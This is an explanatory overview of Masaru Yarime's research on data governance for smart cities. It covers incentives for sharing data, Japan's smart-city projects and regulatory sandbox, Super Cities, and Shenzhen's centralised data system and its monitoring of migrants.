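# Masaru Yarime on data governance and data-driven innovation

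## The problem Yarime starts from: data holders have little reason to share

Data governance means the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, hold, share and use data, and who is accountable for it. Masaru Yarime, an innovation-policy scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), studies how those rules affect data-driven innovation, meaning the new services, products or policies that become possible when someone collects, combines and analyses large amounts of data. Much of this work concerns smart cities, which use sensors, networks and shared data to run services such as energy, transport and health. A bus company records where its vehicles are, a power utility records when households turn on their heating, and a hospital records who is ill. A city government that combined these records might prepare for a cold snap better than any of the three alone.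 Yarime asks why city governments often can't combine such data, and what public policy could do about it.

Yarime trained as a chemical engineer at the University of Tokyo and the California Institute of Technology, then took a doctorate in the economics and policy of innovation at Maastricht University. According to his HKUST staff profile, *Masaru YARIME*, he is an associate professor of public policy and environment, co-directs the university's AI Ethics and Governance Lab, and holds honorary or visiting posts at University College London, the University of Tokyo and Tohoku University. He is also an editor of the journal Data & Policy, where he has been developing two special collections on data governance, one about smart cities and one about sustainability in general. The description of the collections suggests that he is mainly interested in who owns data, what would persuade people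 to share it, how to protect privacy and keep public trust, and how to move data across borders. It also mentions regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited trials of a new technology or service under relaxed or adapted rules and official supervision.

### The 2017 argument

Yarime (2017), a short article in *Sustainability Science* titled *Facilitating data-intensive approaches to innovation for sustainability*, argued that a city's problems, such as air pollution, energy supply and resilience to disasters, affect one another in ways that keep changing. A department that looks only at its own data will miss these interactions, so someone has to assemble data from many fields. Science Trends' summary of the article, *Data-intensive Approaches To Creating Innovation For Sustainable Smart Cities*, describes early attempts to do this. The Data Integration and Analysis System holds data on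 weather, air, water, energy, buildings, land use, health and the economy, among other things. The Beijing City Lab uses open urban data to map the spread of cities in fine detail. These projects show that people can assemble such data, but not that a city made better decisions because of it.

Open data is data that anyone may obtain and reuse, usually under a standard licence. Yarime expects a good deal from it. Researchers can check each other's results, avoid repeating work and build new datasets from old ones, while citizens can see more of what their government is doing. But he gives many reasons why opening data has not been enough. Holders have released too little of it, and what they release needs cleaning and checking before anyone can rely on it. Standards differ, which harms interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange data and use it correctly. For example, two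 agencies can both publish traffic counts but number the roads differently. The bodies that run sharing platforms often lack a clear legal basis. Some data also raises questions of ownership, privacy, confidentiality, policing or national security that technical standards cannot settle.

These obstacles matter more in some fields than in others, so Yarime proposes sorting city data into data regimes, each being the set of rules and habits about data in one field, such as energy, health or transport. A medical record concerns one identifiable person and stays sensitive for life. A bus's position isn't about any particular person and is out of date within minutes, though a rival company may want it. Household electricity readings reveal when a home is empty, even though they look harmless. A single set of rules for both medical records and bus positions would either expose patients or make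 the bus data useless.

Yarime's typology is meant to help governments choose their instruments. He names formal legislation and administrative regulation for the public sector, and three instruments for the private sector: waivers, by which a holder gives up its rights; common-use licences, which are standard permissions that many holders can adopt; and contracts between particular parties.

### Why holders keep data to themselves

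Each of these instruments will do little unless it changes what a data holder stands to gain or lose. Yarime (2019) put the difficulty most directly in *Data-Driven Innovation for Smart Cities*, a report to the Sumitomo Foundation, which funded his work on open data from 2017 to 2019. He wrote that open access and mutual sharing may benefit society in the long run, but that academic researchers, companies and public agencies "would not necessarily be willing to open their data or share data with others". Policy therefore has to begin with each group's incentives and build institutions around them.

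Yarime does not go through the reasons group by group, but they are easy to think of. A researcher who releases a dataset early may lose the next paper to a competitor. A company may give away a trade secret. An agency has to maintain the data and take the blame for any errors, without a larger budget. Yarime does not want everything opened, because he expects innovation to come from combining published knowledge with the know-how and closed data that researchers and firms keep. He writes in the report that the project suggests policy measures for coordinating open data globally, but he does not name any.

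Suppose, using invented numbers, that a private bus operator holds live vehicle positions and ticket counts that the city wants. Cleaning and supplying the data costs the operator $30,000 a year. If anyone may use the data, rivals can identify the operator's best routes and take business worth $70,000. The operator also gains $40,000, because the city can retime its traffic lights so that the buses run faster. Sharing therefore loses the operator $60,000, while the city's residents gain $300,000 in shorter journeys. The operator and residents together would be $240,000 better off, but the operator still has a financial reason to refuse. It will agree only if its own gain, plus any payment, exceeds the cost of supplying the data plus the business it expects to lose.

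| Arrangement (invented figures, $ a year) | Operator | City | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open sharing, no payment | −60,000 | +300,000 | +240,000 |
| Open sharing, city pays 100,000 | +40,000 | +200,000 | +240,000 |
| Legal duty, token compliance | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Restricted licence, 5% risk of a leak | +6,500 | +200,000 | +206,500 |

The city could pay the operator for the data, and any sum between $60,000 and $300,000 would leave both sides better off. But the city's gain is in residents' time, which does not show up in the transport department's accounts, and a department with only $50,000 to spend cannot make an offer that the operator would accept. The operator also knows its costs better than the city does and can exaggerate them. Franke and Gailhofer (2021), in *Data Governance and Regulation for Sustainable Smart Cities*, also worry that holders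 in data markets will tend to sell to the highest bidder and that public interests will come second. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a Google affiliate's 2017 plan for a smart district on Toronto's waterfront. When residents objected to the collection of data in public spaces, the company proposed a trust to look after "urban data". The category stayed vague, the company designed the trust from the top down, and the trust failed.

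If the law imposes a $150,000 fine for not sharing data, sharing at a loss of $60,000 becomes the better choice for an operator. But the operator may be able to spend only $10,000 publishing late, incomplete files that meet the letter of the law but are useless. To prevent this, an official must be able to recognize such files and have the power to act. Franke and Gailhofer also warn that public utilities required to share may lose so much ground to competitors that the service itself suffers. Barcelona has instead put the duty in its procurement contracts, which require contractors to hand over data of public value in machine-readable form. Bidders can then at least include the cost of sharing in their price.

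With a restricted licence, the city may use the data for planning but may not pass it on. App developers lose access, so the city's gain falls to $200,000. If the operator puts the chance of a leak to its rivals at 5 percent, its expected loss is $3,500 and it comes out $6,500 ahead without any payment. If it puts the chance above one in seven, it refuses again. Even when each operator's licence is reasonable, the licences together can leave a city with data that nobody may lawfully combine. Route Fifty's *Can real-time transit data really be open?* (2017) reported that American states and municipalities had no single standard for open-data licences, and that developers who wanted to combine sources had to obtain legal permission for each.

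### Whether the city really gains

The bus example takes the city's $300,000 as given, but Yarime's later work gives reason to be careful with such figures. In *A review of data-intensive approaches for sustainability* (2019), Asokan, Yarime and Onuki cite his earlier articles for the hope that data-intensive methods will support experiments, social learning and better decisions, but note that the effects of these methods are poorly understood. By data-intensive methods they mean using surveys, monitoring stations, phones, satellites and social media to produce indicators, predictions or experimental results. They warn that such results can pass for "objective" even though people have made choices at every step.

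Some of the review's examples concern what people decide to count. Countries define "forest" differently, and they base their definitions on the potential for harvesting timber rather than the health of the woodland. Experts who assessed a fishery used the state of the stock when they began work as their baseline, which hid earlier losses. Other examples concern how people interpret data. One publication reported 29 analyses of a single dataset. The review also found large gaps. In April 2017, 84 of the indicators for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals had no internationally established method, while 82 were conceptually clear and available for at least half of all countries. When the UN body in charge consulted on its indicators, organisations submitted 240 comments on the education goal and 19 on the climate goal.

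Asokan and colleagues recommend involving several disciplines and the communities concerned to reveal the choices behind a number. In the bus example, this would mean asking whose journeys the city counted. They reviewed the literature and used tallies from existing databases. They did not follow a city through a decision to see whether the data misled it, so the review supports caution about claims of objectivity but does not measure how often the harm occurs.

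Franke and Gailhofer, whose article Yarime handled as editor, regard the effect of different governance options on sustainability as an open question. Wider access to data will not by itself make a city greener. A navigation service with excellent data can send each driver along the fastest route and so increase total traffic and emissions. Large technology firms will still be better at analysing whatever data a city opens. Franke and Gailhofer cite research on transport in nine cities which suggests that open data has contributed to sustainable innovation, but they find no comprehensive study comparing different open-data strategies.

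Franke and Gailhofer are more hopeful about a model in which citizens decide together how others may use data about them. Residents might, for instance, let a transport algorithm use data about their movements only if it also takes account of air pollution. But Franke and Gailhofer think it unrealistic to publicly debate every use of data, and they expect cities to need a mixture of private rights, open data and collective control. Their argument is conceptual, and they present it as a guide for future empirical research.

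### Comparing countries

Yarime had already designed such research. From April 2018 to March 2021 he led a comparison of Japan, the United States, Europe and China, funded by a Japanese public research grant of 5.3 million yen. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation had just come into force, and China's cybersecurity law was a year old. In the final report, *Innovation Systems of Smart Cities*, Yarime (2022) noted that researchers had not yet adequately examined how such laws affect innovation. He uses "innovation system" to mean all the firms, universities, public bodies and rules from which new technology emerges.

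Yarime spent the first year mainly on a survey of the literature. The plan was then to build databases of scientific papers, patents, research consortia and demonstration projects, and use them to map who works with whom in each region. Two organisations count as connected if their staff wrote a paper together, applied for a patent together or took part in the same project. The map would not show why organisations share data or don't, how they handle standards and intellectual property, what their business model is or who pays for upkeep, so interviews with people in universities, companies and public bodies would follow. By early 2020, Yarime reported that the team had built databases and held interviews.

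The project also examined several answers to who should own data. Patents and copyright cover some of it. A plain list of readings may involve too little creativity for copyright, so Yarime considered protection for uncreative databases, including a separate database right that rewards the work of compilation. This would strengthen the bus operator's position and might encourage it to collect more data, but it would also make reuse harder. A data commons, a pool that its members govern jointly, would tend to have the opposite effect, but it raises the old problem of who pays to maintain the pool.

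The final report does not establish which of these works best. It lists the questions the project examined, but gives no count of interviews, no measurements of the networks and no ranking of the four regions or the ownership options. The publications it lists do not answer the question either. They include 25 distinct journal articles (35 entries, ten of them repeats), most of them about energy or the environment. Judging by their titles, none compares smart cities across all four regions; the nearest is a study of research and practice in Sweden and Japan. Yarime did present comparisons of Japan, the United States and China at conferences in Seoul in 2018 and Tokyo in 2019.

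The Social Science Research Council's *New Abe Fellows Network Research Grant Awardees* (2024) announced a grant for a team led by Yarime to study how smart cities in the same three countries deal with data privacy. HKUST dates the project from July 2024 to March 2025 and marks it as finished. The 2026 publications that the university displays with the project include a chapter on data governance for AI in climate policy and papers on clean technology, cloud-computing emissions and research collaboration, but none of their titles refers to the three-country comparison.

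## Japan: organising partners and testing new services under adapted rules

Before he began the four-region comparison, Yarime had tried part of its method on Japan. *Japan's Experience of Creating Innovation for Smart Cities* (Yarime, 2018) examines which organisations were building the country's smart cities and how they were connected. He wrote it for the research institute of Japan's aid agency, as a source of lessons for developing countries. The paper draws on his work with Martin Karlsson. Their chapter on the same subject, *Examining The Technological Innovation Systems Of Smart Cities* (Yarime and Karlsson, 2018), describes smart cities as systems through which the suppliers and users of a service exchange energy and information. Yarime and Karlsson put energy first because Japan's smart cities began with it.

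### From power grids to smart cities

In an interview with the news site OpenGov Asia, Yarime traced the idea of the smart city to the energy sector, where networks were ageing and companies were under pressure to cut costs. In the 2000s the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a funding agency under Japan's economy ministry, paid for projects that connected solar and wind power to the grid. In 2010 the ministry launched four larger demonstrations, which ran from 2011 to 2014. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, utilities imposed planned blackouts, and critics said they cut off poorer regions more often. The demonstrations became more urgent because Japan now had a greater need for systems that could reduce demand at peak hours or keep a district running when a power station failed.

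| City | Households | What the project tried |
|---|---|---|
| Yokohama | 4,000 | Energy management in homes and large buildings, with renewable power and electric vehicles |
| Toyota | 67 | Using energy where it is produced, with solar panels, fuel cells and batteries |
| Keihanna | 700 | Showing residents their energy use and advising them on how to save |
| Kitakyushu | 180 | Prices that change with demand, with power from local steel and metal companies |

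Many of the homes had a home energy management system, which displays a household's use of electricity, gas and water and can control its appliances. Yarime credits the four projects with speeding up learning and lowering component prices, but he gives no figures for prices or for the energy households saved. He found that companies were reluctant to take over the projects from the government because nobody had found a reliable way to make money from them.

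The government has since widened the idea under the name Society 5.0. In his report on the four-region project, Yarime describes this as a policy of merging cyberspace and physical space to create a "super-smart society". He has also written about it with Brendan Barrett and Andrew DeWit. DeWit had earlier written, according to a summary by the research group URENIO (2018), that Japanese smart cities stand out for their attention to energy and disasters, and for building up from small local systems rather than strengthening the national grid. Kitakyushu's pricing trial shows Society 5.0 on a small scale. A meter records demand, the price rises and households use less. Doing the same across transport and health requires data from holders in different fields, who may refuse for the reasons Yarime had already described.

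### Who took part

To find out who was involved, Yarime built a database of 22 projects and two consortia from trade journals, research reports, websites and interviews. He mapped the organisations' connections through shared projects and measured their degree centrality and betweenness centrality. Degree centrality counts an organisation's connections. Betweenness centrality is high for an organisation that lies on the shortest paths between many pairs of others. Suppose ten firms work on one project and ten on another, and a funding agency is the only member of both. Each firm has ten connections and the agency has twenty. The agency also links all 100 pairs of firms from different projects, so its betweenness is 100, while every firm's is zero.

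Hitachi had the highest betweenness (5,213), followed by Toshiba (3,736), the trading company Mitsubishi Corporation, and NEDO. NEDO had only 28 connections against Hitachi's 74, so it probably owes its rank to linking groups that otherwise had little contact. The University of Tokyo came eleventh with just 13 connections. The large power utilities were less central than one might expect. After Fukushima, many of them had little money for new technology, and government grants paid for most of the work they still did on it.

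These scores reflect membership more than contribution. A firm that joins a project with 60 other members gains up to 60 connections, even if it never speaks to most of those members. IBM and the toilet maker TOTO have identical scores on both measures, probably because they belonged to the same projects. The scores cannot show whether either gave the other any data. The paper also leaves details of the data and procedure to an appendix marked as still to come, so readers cannot check the map.

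Yarime's account of what happened inside the projects is more useful to someone choosing partners. Membership stayed fairly closed, and few new companies joined. The groups learned a good deal but shared little of it with outsiders. Uncertainty about future rules and the electricity market's history of monopoly discouraged entrepreneurs, and people came to see smart cities as a field for large, established industrial companies.

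Smaller firms played a larger part in smart homes and appliances, and knowledge spread better there. A common standard seems to have helped. Electronics companies had formed the ECHONET consortium in 1997 to develop an open way for appliances to communicate, but consumers showed little interest, and competing protocols raised costs for manufacturers. In 2011 the consortium developed ECHONET Lite, which allows a home energy controller to exchange data with appliances from different makers. The ministry and NEDO had set up an industry alliance, which recommended the new standard, and more companies joined the consortium. The government also began subsidising the controllers after Fukushima, so the standard was not the only cause.

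### Who controlled the data

Even when systems are interoperable, sharing data between them requires permission. In the four-city period, neighbourhoods balanced their supply and demand through community energy management systems. Yarime told OpenGov Asia that the operator of such a system controlled access to its data, and that other parties could not easily get it. He knew of no uniform rule on who owned or managed the data; this depended on local circumstances.

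Each city had a consortium of local government, companies and users. But Yarime saw that the big companies knew more than the local governments, some of which did not understand the latest technology well enough to negotiate on equal terms. A city that does not know what a system records is unlikely to ask for the records in the contract. Yarime suggests that local governments hire experts from the private sector for now and develop their own staff over time. Hiring from the private sector has a drawback, since the people who know most about a system may come from the company that sells it.

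He also wants residents to join the consortia early and help design the projects. His 2018 paper reports little resistance to smart energy technology on grounds of privacy or health. He attributes this to the oil crises of the 1970s, after which most Japanese people accepted that the country had to save energy. That acceptance may not extend to other uses of data. A research unit at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives completed its *Smart City Data Governance Guidelines* after a public workshop in 2023. The guidelines report that some smart-city projects have stalled because they began using data before citizens were ready for it. The unit had studied Kashiwanoha, a smart-city project near Tokyo, through a laboratory that the university runs with Hitachi. It warns against collecting data simply because the technology makes it possible.

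### Testing a service that the law did not foresee

Even willing partners may find that their service is illegal, or that nobody can tell them whether it is. Yarime was already calling for "safe spaces for experimentation" in 2017, according to Science Trends. In 2020 he wrote a chapter on the opportunities and challenges of regulatory sandboxes for smart cities in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a collection from the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU). According to Keio University's *New Open-Access Publication* (2020), the collection consists of eight policy papers, which an advisory board and the project's members discussed at two online meetings. Google, whose affiliate had planned the Toronto district, and a United Nations commission supported the collection.

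Japan opened its own sandbox in 2018 and made it permanent in 2021. The Cabinet Secretariat's guide, *The Regulatory Sandbox*, sets out the procedure. A company first consults a team in the Cabinet Secretariat, which deals with all the ministries on the company's behalf. The company then submits a plan to the minister responsible for the relevant rule. The plan must state what the company will test, where and for how long, who will take part, how they will give consent and who will pay. It must also include a hypothesis about how the law could change while still serving its purpose, such as protecting road safety.

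An expert committee reviews the minister's opinion before the minister decides. To gain approval, the company must show it can carry out the plan reliably, including the part about consent. During the trial it has to keep participants safe, and afterwards it reports the results. The ministries must then act to remove or relax rules where the results justify it. The guide does not mention making rules stricter, although a trial might well show that a rule is too weak.

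The third criterion for approval is that the plan must comply with existing law. A company may ask for special measures that lift a rule during the trial, but this takes longer, and the official list of trials shows such measures for only one plan, a 2020 test of insurance among groups of individuals. Companies usually design the trial so that the rule does not apply or so that they still obey it. For example, a cryptocurrency platform avoided counting as a business by limiting its users and charging nothing, and estate agents who tested electronic documents also sent signed paper copies.

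The best-known case concerns electric scooters, which people needed a driving licence to ride on public roads. In October 2019 ministers approved separate plans from two scooter-sharing companies, Luup and mobby ride. The companies let people without licences ride on university campuses, which do not count as public roads, and used questionnaires to ask about speed, riding locations and helmet use. Luup's approval ran until December 2019 and mobby ride's until April 2020. Okada (2023), a Cabinet Secretariat official, reports in the presentation *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox* that Japan revised its Road Traffic Act after such a trial.

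The campus trials show that a company can gather evidence for changing a law without first breaking it. They provide weaker evidence about safety, because a campus has slower and lighter traffic than a city street, and a questionnaire covering a few months will probably miss rare but serious accidents. Consent is also harder to obtain than it appears from the application form. The scooter riders could agree to take part, but the trial also involved an unspecified number of pedestrians, not all of whom had agreed. A city that tests cameras or movement sensors would have the same difficulty with passers-by.

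Okada lists a separate procedure through which companies can clear up "gray zones" in the law without a trial. By December 2022, it had handled 240 projects, while the sandbox had approved 29.

### Super Cities and linked data

Japan's Super City scheme is meant to change several rules together in one place so that different services can work with the same data, whereas a sandbox usually tests one service at a time. Parliament created the scheme in 2020 by amending the law on National Strategic Special Zones, areas where the government relaxes national rules to try out reforms. The government chose Tsukuba and Osaka for the scheme in 2022.

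Each Super City is supposed to have a data linkage platform, which connects databases held by different bodies so that they don't all have to be copied into one central store. Suppose a city wants to send a minibus to take elderly patients to hospital appointments. The hospital gives the booking service the time and place of each appointment through the platform but keeps the medical records, so a thief who broke into the booking service would not find everyone's medical history there. The bus company supplies the position of its nearest vehicle in the same way.

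This arrangement distributes the data but may not distribute control as widely. Whoever runs the platform can influence which services connect to it and on what terms, much as the operators of community energy systems did. The platform also doesn't remove the hospital's reasons for refusing to share, but it reduces what the hospital has to give away, which could make an agreement easier.

The city must establish that residents support the plan as a whole, and a service that uses someone's personal data will normally need that person's consent as well. If 70 percent of residents voted for the minibus plan, that vote would not allow the booking service to access the appointments of the other 30 percent. But if many of them refuse consent, the city may lack the data to plan a service for the people who need it most.

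In February 2026 Japan was still trying to build up this kind of sharing. Adams and Murata (2026), in *The Cognitive Computing Continuum Policy Landscape*, report that interest is growing in a government push for smart cities and data spaces, where organisations share data under common rules. They also find that online government has lagged and that Japan's many small businesses have been slow to digitise. Slow digitisation limits sharing because a platform cannot connect records that a small clinic or shop still keeps on paper.

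### How much the trials have taught

The strongest argument for sandboxes is that they lead to better rules. By March 2025 Japanese ministers had approved 33 plans from 152 organisations, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. Use has been narrower than these totals suggest, because a single trial of electronic documents for property leases accounts for 113 of the organisations. The other 32 plans involved only 39. Ministers approved 13 plans by October 2019 but only four between January 2023 and March 2025.

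Some trials came before a change in the law. Besides revising its rules for scooters, Japan changed those for property transactions and leases, and made a special provision for notifying debtors electronically that their debt has passed to a new creditor. In other cases, whether to change the law seems to have remained an open question. The drug company Taisho won approval in 2021 to test vending machines for non-prescription medicines, and ministers approved another of its vending-machine trials in 2025. Seven of the 33 plans concern blockchain records of transferred claims, so companies have tested fewer different questions than the total implies. The official list gives the law each trial concerned but not what happened to that law afterwards, so it is hard to calculate a success rate.

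The list is even less encouraging about whether sandboxes will solve the data-sharing problem Yarime describes. Only two of the 33 plans name Japan's personal information law among the main laws involved, and both date from 2019. In one, Kansai Electric Power and Cowliss tried to stop people from opening accounts under someone else's name. The other used biometrics in emergency medical care. Japan has used its sandbox mainly to test products, financial services and paperwork, and has learned little from it about whether a city can safely combine data from several holders.

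Sandboxes may also favour the companies that enter them. A participant gets to know the officials who will rewrite the rule and drafts the first proposal for the new one. Its competitors and the people who might bear the risks may have no such opportunity. Officials who have invested time in a trial may also want it to succeed. The Japanese list includes small firms such as Luup alongside Panasonic, Mizuho and Coca-Cola Japan, so entry looks more open than it was in the smart-city projects that Yarime mapped. But the list covers only approved plans, so it leaves out companies that were refused or never applied.

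Results from a small trial may not hold elsewhere, because volunteers tend to be keener than the general public and companies take extra care while officials are watching. Miller (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI*, a report for the United Nations, recommends working through four phases: technical tests, a sandbox, field pilots and full operation. Tests on historical data can be quick, but trials with real users are slow and can take several years when an AI system supports decisions with serious consequences. Miller therefore advises governments to be selective about which projects they take beyond technical testing. He draws on ten interviews with people who had worked on such projects, in settings from Rwanda to Singapore. The report describes practical difficulties well, but it does not compare services that went through a sandbox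 with similar ones that did not.

Many of the Japanese trials were short by Miller's standard. Some lasted a month or two, and few were approved for more than a year. The procedure in the Cabinet Secretariat's guide ends when ministries change the rule. It does not require anyone to check afterwards whether the results from the campus were repeated on the street.

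## Shenzhen: a city government that controls the data

Japan designed its Super City platforms to leave data with the bodies that collected it. Shenzhen, a technology centre next to Hong Kong, has instead put its city government in charge of the data. *Institutional Development of Data Governance for Smart Cities in China* (Xie, Luo and Yarime, 2023) traces how this happened and what it achieved. A journal version followed in 2024, and Yarime condensed it into a policy brief, *Data Governance for Smart Cities in China* (2024).

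The study is based on government documents, including internal papers from one district, and two interviews with an employee of Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat. Tencent is one of the city's largest technology contractors, so it has an interest in how people see the system. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no residents. The interviews took place in 2020, before the city passed its main data regulation, so they can't show how it has worked.

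### From separate databases to shared ones

Shenzhen began building networks and databases in the late 1990s and moved some public services online in the 2000s. But each department kept its own records, and a resident whose problem involved two departments could have trouble getting it resolved. The online services also covered only people with a local hukou, the household registration that determines access to much local welfare. More than 60 percent of residents were migrant workers without one. They moved and changed jobs often, and the city knew too little about them to plan for their needs.

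In 2013 the city launched Zhi Wang ("net weaving"), which divided Shenzhen into about 15,000 community grids and sent workers with mobile devices to collect information in each. Their reports went into a common database covering population, officials, housing and public events, and departments across the government could consult it. According to Xie and colleagues, the project broke down the barriers between departments because the top of the city government directed it.

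Under a 2015 rule, the city owns all the data its departments collect. The department that collected a dataset manages it, and the others may use it. Previously, a department that wanted data had to persuade the holder to share it. Sharing is now the default, and a department needs special approval to withhold data.

In 2020 the Tencent employee still described coordination between departments as a major obstacle, because the departments lacked well-established rules for exchanging data. A department can accept that the city owns its records and still supply them late or in a format nobody else can use. The city's information centre is supposed to standardise the files, but there are too many for it to keep up.

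The city also runs an open data platform with datasets from its education, finance, labour, transport and other agencies. Software can request the data through APIs. Companies, researchers and residents may use the platform, but government departments remain the main users of the city's data. Xie and colleagues say that bureaucratic resistance kept the city from extending the 2015 sharing rule to the public.

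### One resident's record

For example, a grid worker might visit a woman from Hunan who rents a flat in Shenzhen and works in an electronics factory, and enter her details into a phone. These workers record information including identity numbers, biometric information, ethnicity, occupation, contacts and rental contracts (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2023, *Weaving the Net*). The phone sends her record to the common database, and the city then owns it. The education department might use it to plan a school place for her daughter, and the police might consult it in a fraud case.

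Outsiders face more barriers. A researcher must go through a strict approval procedure and may then see only data without sensitive personal information. According to the Tencent interview, this excludes in particular data about groups of fewer than 20 people. Averages for small groups can reveal personal information. If only one woman from Hunan lives in a building, for example, the average income of the building's Hunanese women is her income. Xie and colleagues write that the approval procedure also applies to agencies, but they don't explain how this fits with sharing by default or with police work, which often requires a name.

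The threshold of 20 gives limited protection by itself. Suppose a researcher learns that 30 tenants earn an average of 6,000 yuan a month, and that the average rises to 6,100 yuan when the woman is included. Both groups meet the threshold, but their total incomes are 180,000 and 189,100 yuan, so she must earn 9,100 yuan. To prevent this, the city would have to compare each request with earlier ones or slightly alter the figures it releases. The study does not report whether the city does either.

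Officials also say that residents give their private data with informed consent, but Xie and colleagues conclude that residents are not well informed about what the city collects or why. Zhao and Douglas-Jones quote a grid worker who wrote online that nobody in the grid would report voluntarily. Supervisors checked the work every month and fined workers 300 yuan if they had missed three or more people. One anonymous post can't show how common this was, but a worker under such a rule has a strong reason to complete the record whether or not the resident is willing.

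### What Tencent builds and what it may see

Tencent and other technology firms build the data platforms but do not collect the data. For a large project, the city usually signs one contract with a general contractor. Tencent, Huawei and Ping An Technology are among the firms that bid for this work. The contractor may bring in telecoms operators, hardware makers and software firms, but the city can hold the contractor responsible if one of them delivers something faulty.

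The firm that builds a platform also maintains it at first. Once the platform runs reliably, the data move to the government's own cloud and the government takes over. For example, Tencent developed and first operated a city service app called Shen i Nin, and later transferred its data to the city.

Xie and colleagues report that the government carefully manages the firms' access to sensitive data. They do not describe what Tencent's engineers can open while Tencent runs a platform, or how the city checks that no copies remain afterwards. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) does require state bodies to supervise such contractors, and it forbids contractors to keep, use or pass on government data without authorization.

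The city may also have less control in practice than it has by law, because it does not always have the staff to run the systems it has taken over. If it must call Tencent back to repair a serious fault, it still depends on the company, much as Japanese local governments depended on the large firms in their consortia. The conference paper proposes state-owned companies that would gradually learn to manage the systems. This would keep sensitive data away from private firms, but residents could turn to even fewer people outside the government who know how the systems work.

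### Data that the city does not already hold

The 2015 rule applied only to data that departments already had. In 2021 Shenzhen adopted a broader regulation, which took effect in January 2022. It introduces the category of public data, meaning data collected or produced in providing public services. This category covers more than the government's own data and might include a private bus operator's vehicle positions. The regulation also gives public bodies a legal basis for acquiring data from companies.

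Xie and colleagues find that the regulation does not define public data in detail or set how much the city should pay companies for their data. If the city paid nothing, the bus operator from the earlier example would again have a reason to supply poor files. Xie and colleagues report this kind of problem in Shenzhen, where companies and residents have too little incentive to provide data and may provide inaccurate information.

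The regulation recognises individuals' "personality rights" in their data, which belong to someone as a person, as privacy does. These rights should give people some control over the commercial use of their data, but it is unclear whether people may also claim a share of the profits. Companies receive rights in the data they lawfully collect. The regulation permits data trading but forbids the sale of personal data obtained without legal authorisation and of public data that has not been lawfully released. According to Calzada (2022), in *Citizens’ Data Privacy in China*, a company that breaks the rules on personal data and security can face a penalty of up to 5 percent of its turnover, capped at 50 million yuan.

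Trading data also requires a price. In 2020 China's central authorities declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Shenzhen then became the first Chinese city to try counting data in its economic statistics, working on the method with local firms such as WeBank. Data is hard to price because the same file of bus positions is worth a lot to a rival operator, something to a property developer and nothing to most other firms. Buyers also can't judge a dataset well without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may no longer need to pay. Xie and colleagues found that companies in the smart city struggled to value their data, which discouraged them from exchanging it.

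### A service for migrants or a way to monitor them

One argument for central control is that the city is short of staff. A Shenzhen official quoted in KrASIA's *China's Shenzhen is using big data* said the city had only about 40,000 civil servants, about 25,000 of them police officers, and had to rely on digital systems to make up for the shortage. He also said the city had been able to predict demand for education and health care since 2013. Planning schools for migrants' children, for example, is difficult without data on where the migrants live.

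Xie and colleagues say Zhi Wang made public services more efficient and easier to reach, and gave residents a channel for opinions and complaints. But they rate citizen participation as "tokenism", the third of four levels on a scale by Paolo Cardullo and Rob Kitchin that rises from non-participation through consumerism and tokenism to citizen power. Residents could comment on the system but could not lead it, help design it or access its data. Xie and colleagues think a top-down project can't rise above tokenism. They suggest that residents could regulate how the city uses the data, and vote on permitted uses through the system itself.

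The study includes no figures on waiting times, school places or complaints resolved, and no interviews with residents, so it is hard to tell how much the services improved.

Zhao and Douglas-Jones see the project differently. They point out that the city's own introduction to Zhi Wang presented it as a means of "managing people through housing", a policy toward migrants that dated from 2003. In 2014 the city's Office of Floating People and Rental Housing became the Community Gridding Management Office. "Floating people" are migrants who have not registered with the city. Zhao and Douglas-Jones use an estimate of 10 to 12 million of them in Shenzhen in 2019.

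In Bao'an, the district with the largest floating population, grid workers ranked rental buildings by their security and hygiene, and by how accurately landlords and tenants reported their details and how well they cooperated. The district added the rank to the landlords' and tenants' records in its social credit system, which rewards or penalises people for their conduct. Tenants with a high rank got priority when they next looked for a home, so the woman from Hunan could find it harder to rent her next flat if she refused to answer questions at the door.

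Zhao and Douglas-Jones drew on policy documents, job advertisements, company publicity and forum posts because the pandemic prevented field research. The documents are good evidence of what officials intended, but the posts probably overrepresent unhappy workers. The sources show that the smart city needed a lot of manual labour. By 2020 the city had recruited 16,000 grid workers, about the same as its number of civil servants, excluding police. Outsourcing companies employed them on short contracts at roughly half the city's average wage.

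Calzada reports a further objection from Große-Bley and Kostka, who did fieldwork in Shenzhen. They found a "creeping centralization" that could reduce lower levels of government to mere users of the city's platforms, without control of their own data. A district office may know its streets better than city hall does, but it has less reason to keep its records accurate if it can't decide what happens to them. Calzada also describes a wide gap between Shenzhen's ambitions for big data and what happens locally. The city may therefore collect a lot of data about each migrant but combine it poorly.

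Much of the disagreement about Zhi Wang concerns the reuse of data. Sharing by default lets the education department find a child who needs a school place, but it also lets agencies use a record for a purpose other than the one it was given for. Yarime argues that asking for consent is not enough to limit the government's power. Residents can't see how agencies obtain and handle their data, so misuse would be hard to detect or prosecute, and the law does not make clear who would decide whether misuse had occurred. A central system could limit reuse, for instance by showing residents who had opened their records, but the study describes no such safeguard in Shenzhen.

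### What the Data Security Law says

Xie and colleagues place Shenzhen's rules within national law, including the Data Security Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, adopted that law on 10 June 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. The committee's legal staff were the main drafters, according to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*. In both the conference paper and the brief, Xie and colleagues mistakenly write that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, introduced the law in September 2021.

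The conference paper also says that China's penalties are limited to warnings and public exposure. The law provides for much more, and the paper mentions confiscated income and suspended operations in the same passage.

| Breach | Highest fine for an organisation (yuan) | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting basic security duties | 500,000 | Warning, order to correct |
| The same, after a refusal to correct it or with serious consequences | 2 million | Suspension, loss of licence |
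| Breaking the rules on "core" state data and endangering national interests | 10 million | Suspension, loss of licence, criminal charges |
| Illegally sending important data abroad, in serious cases | 10 million | Suspension, loss of licence |
| Refusing data to police or security agencies | 500,000 | Warning, order to correct |
| Failure by a state body to protect data | None stated | Sanctions for the officials responsible |

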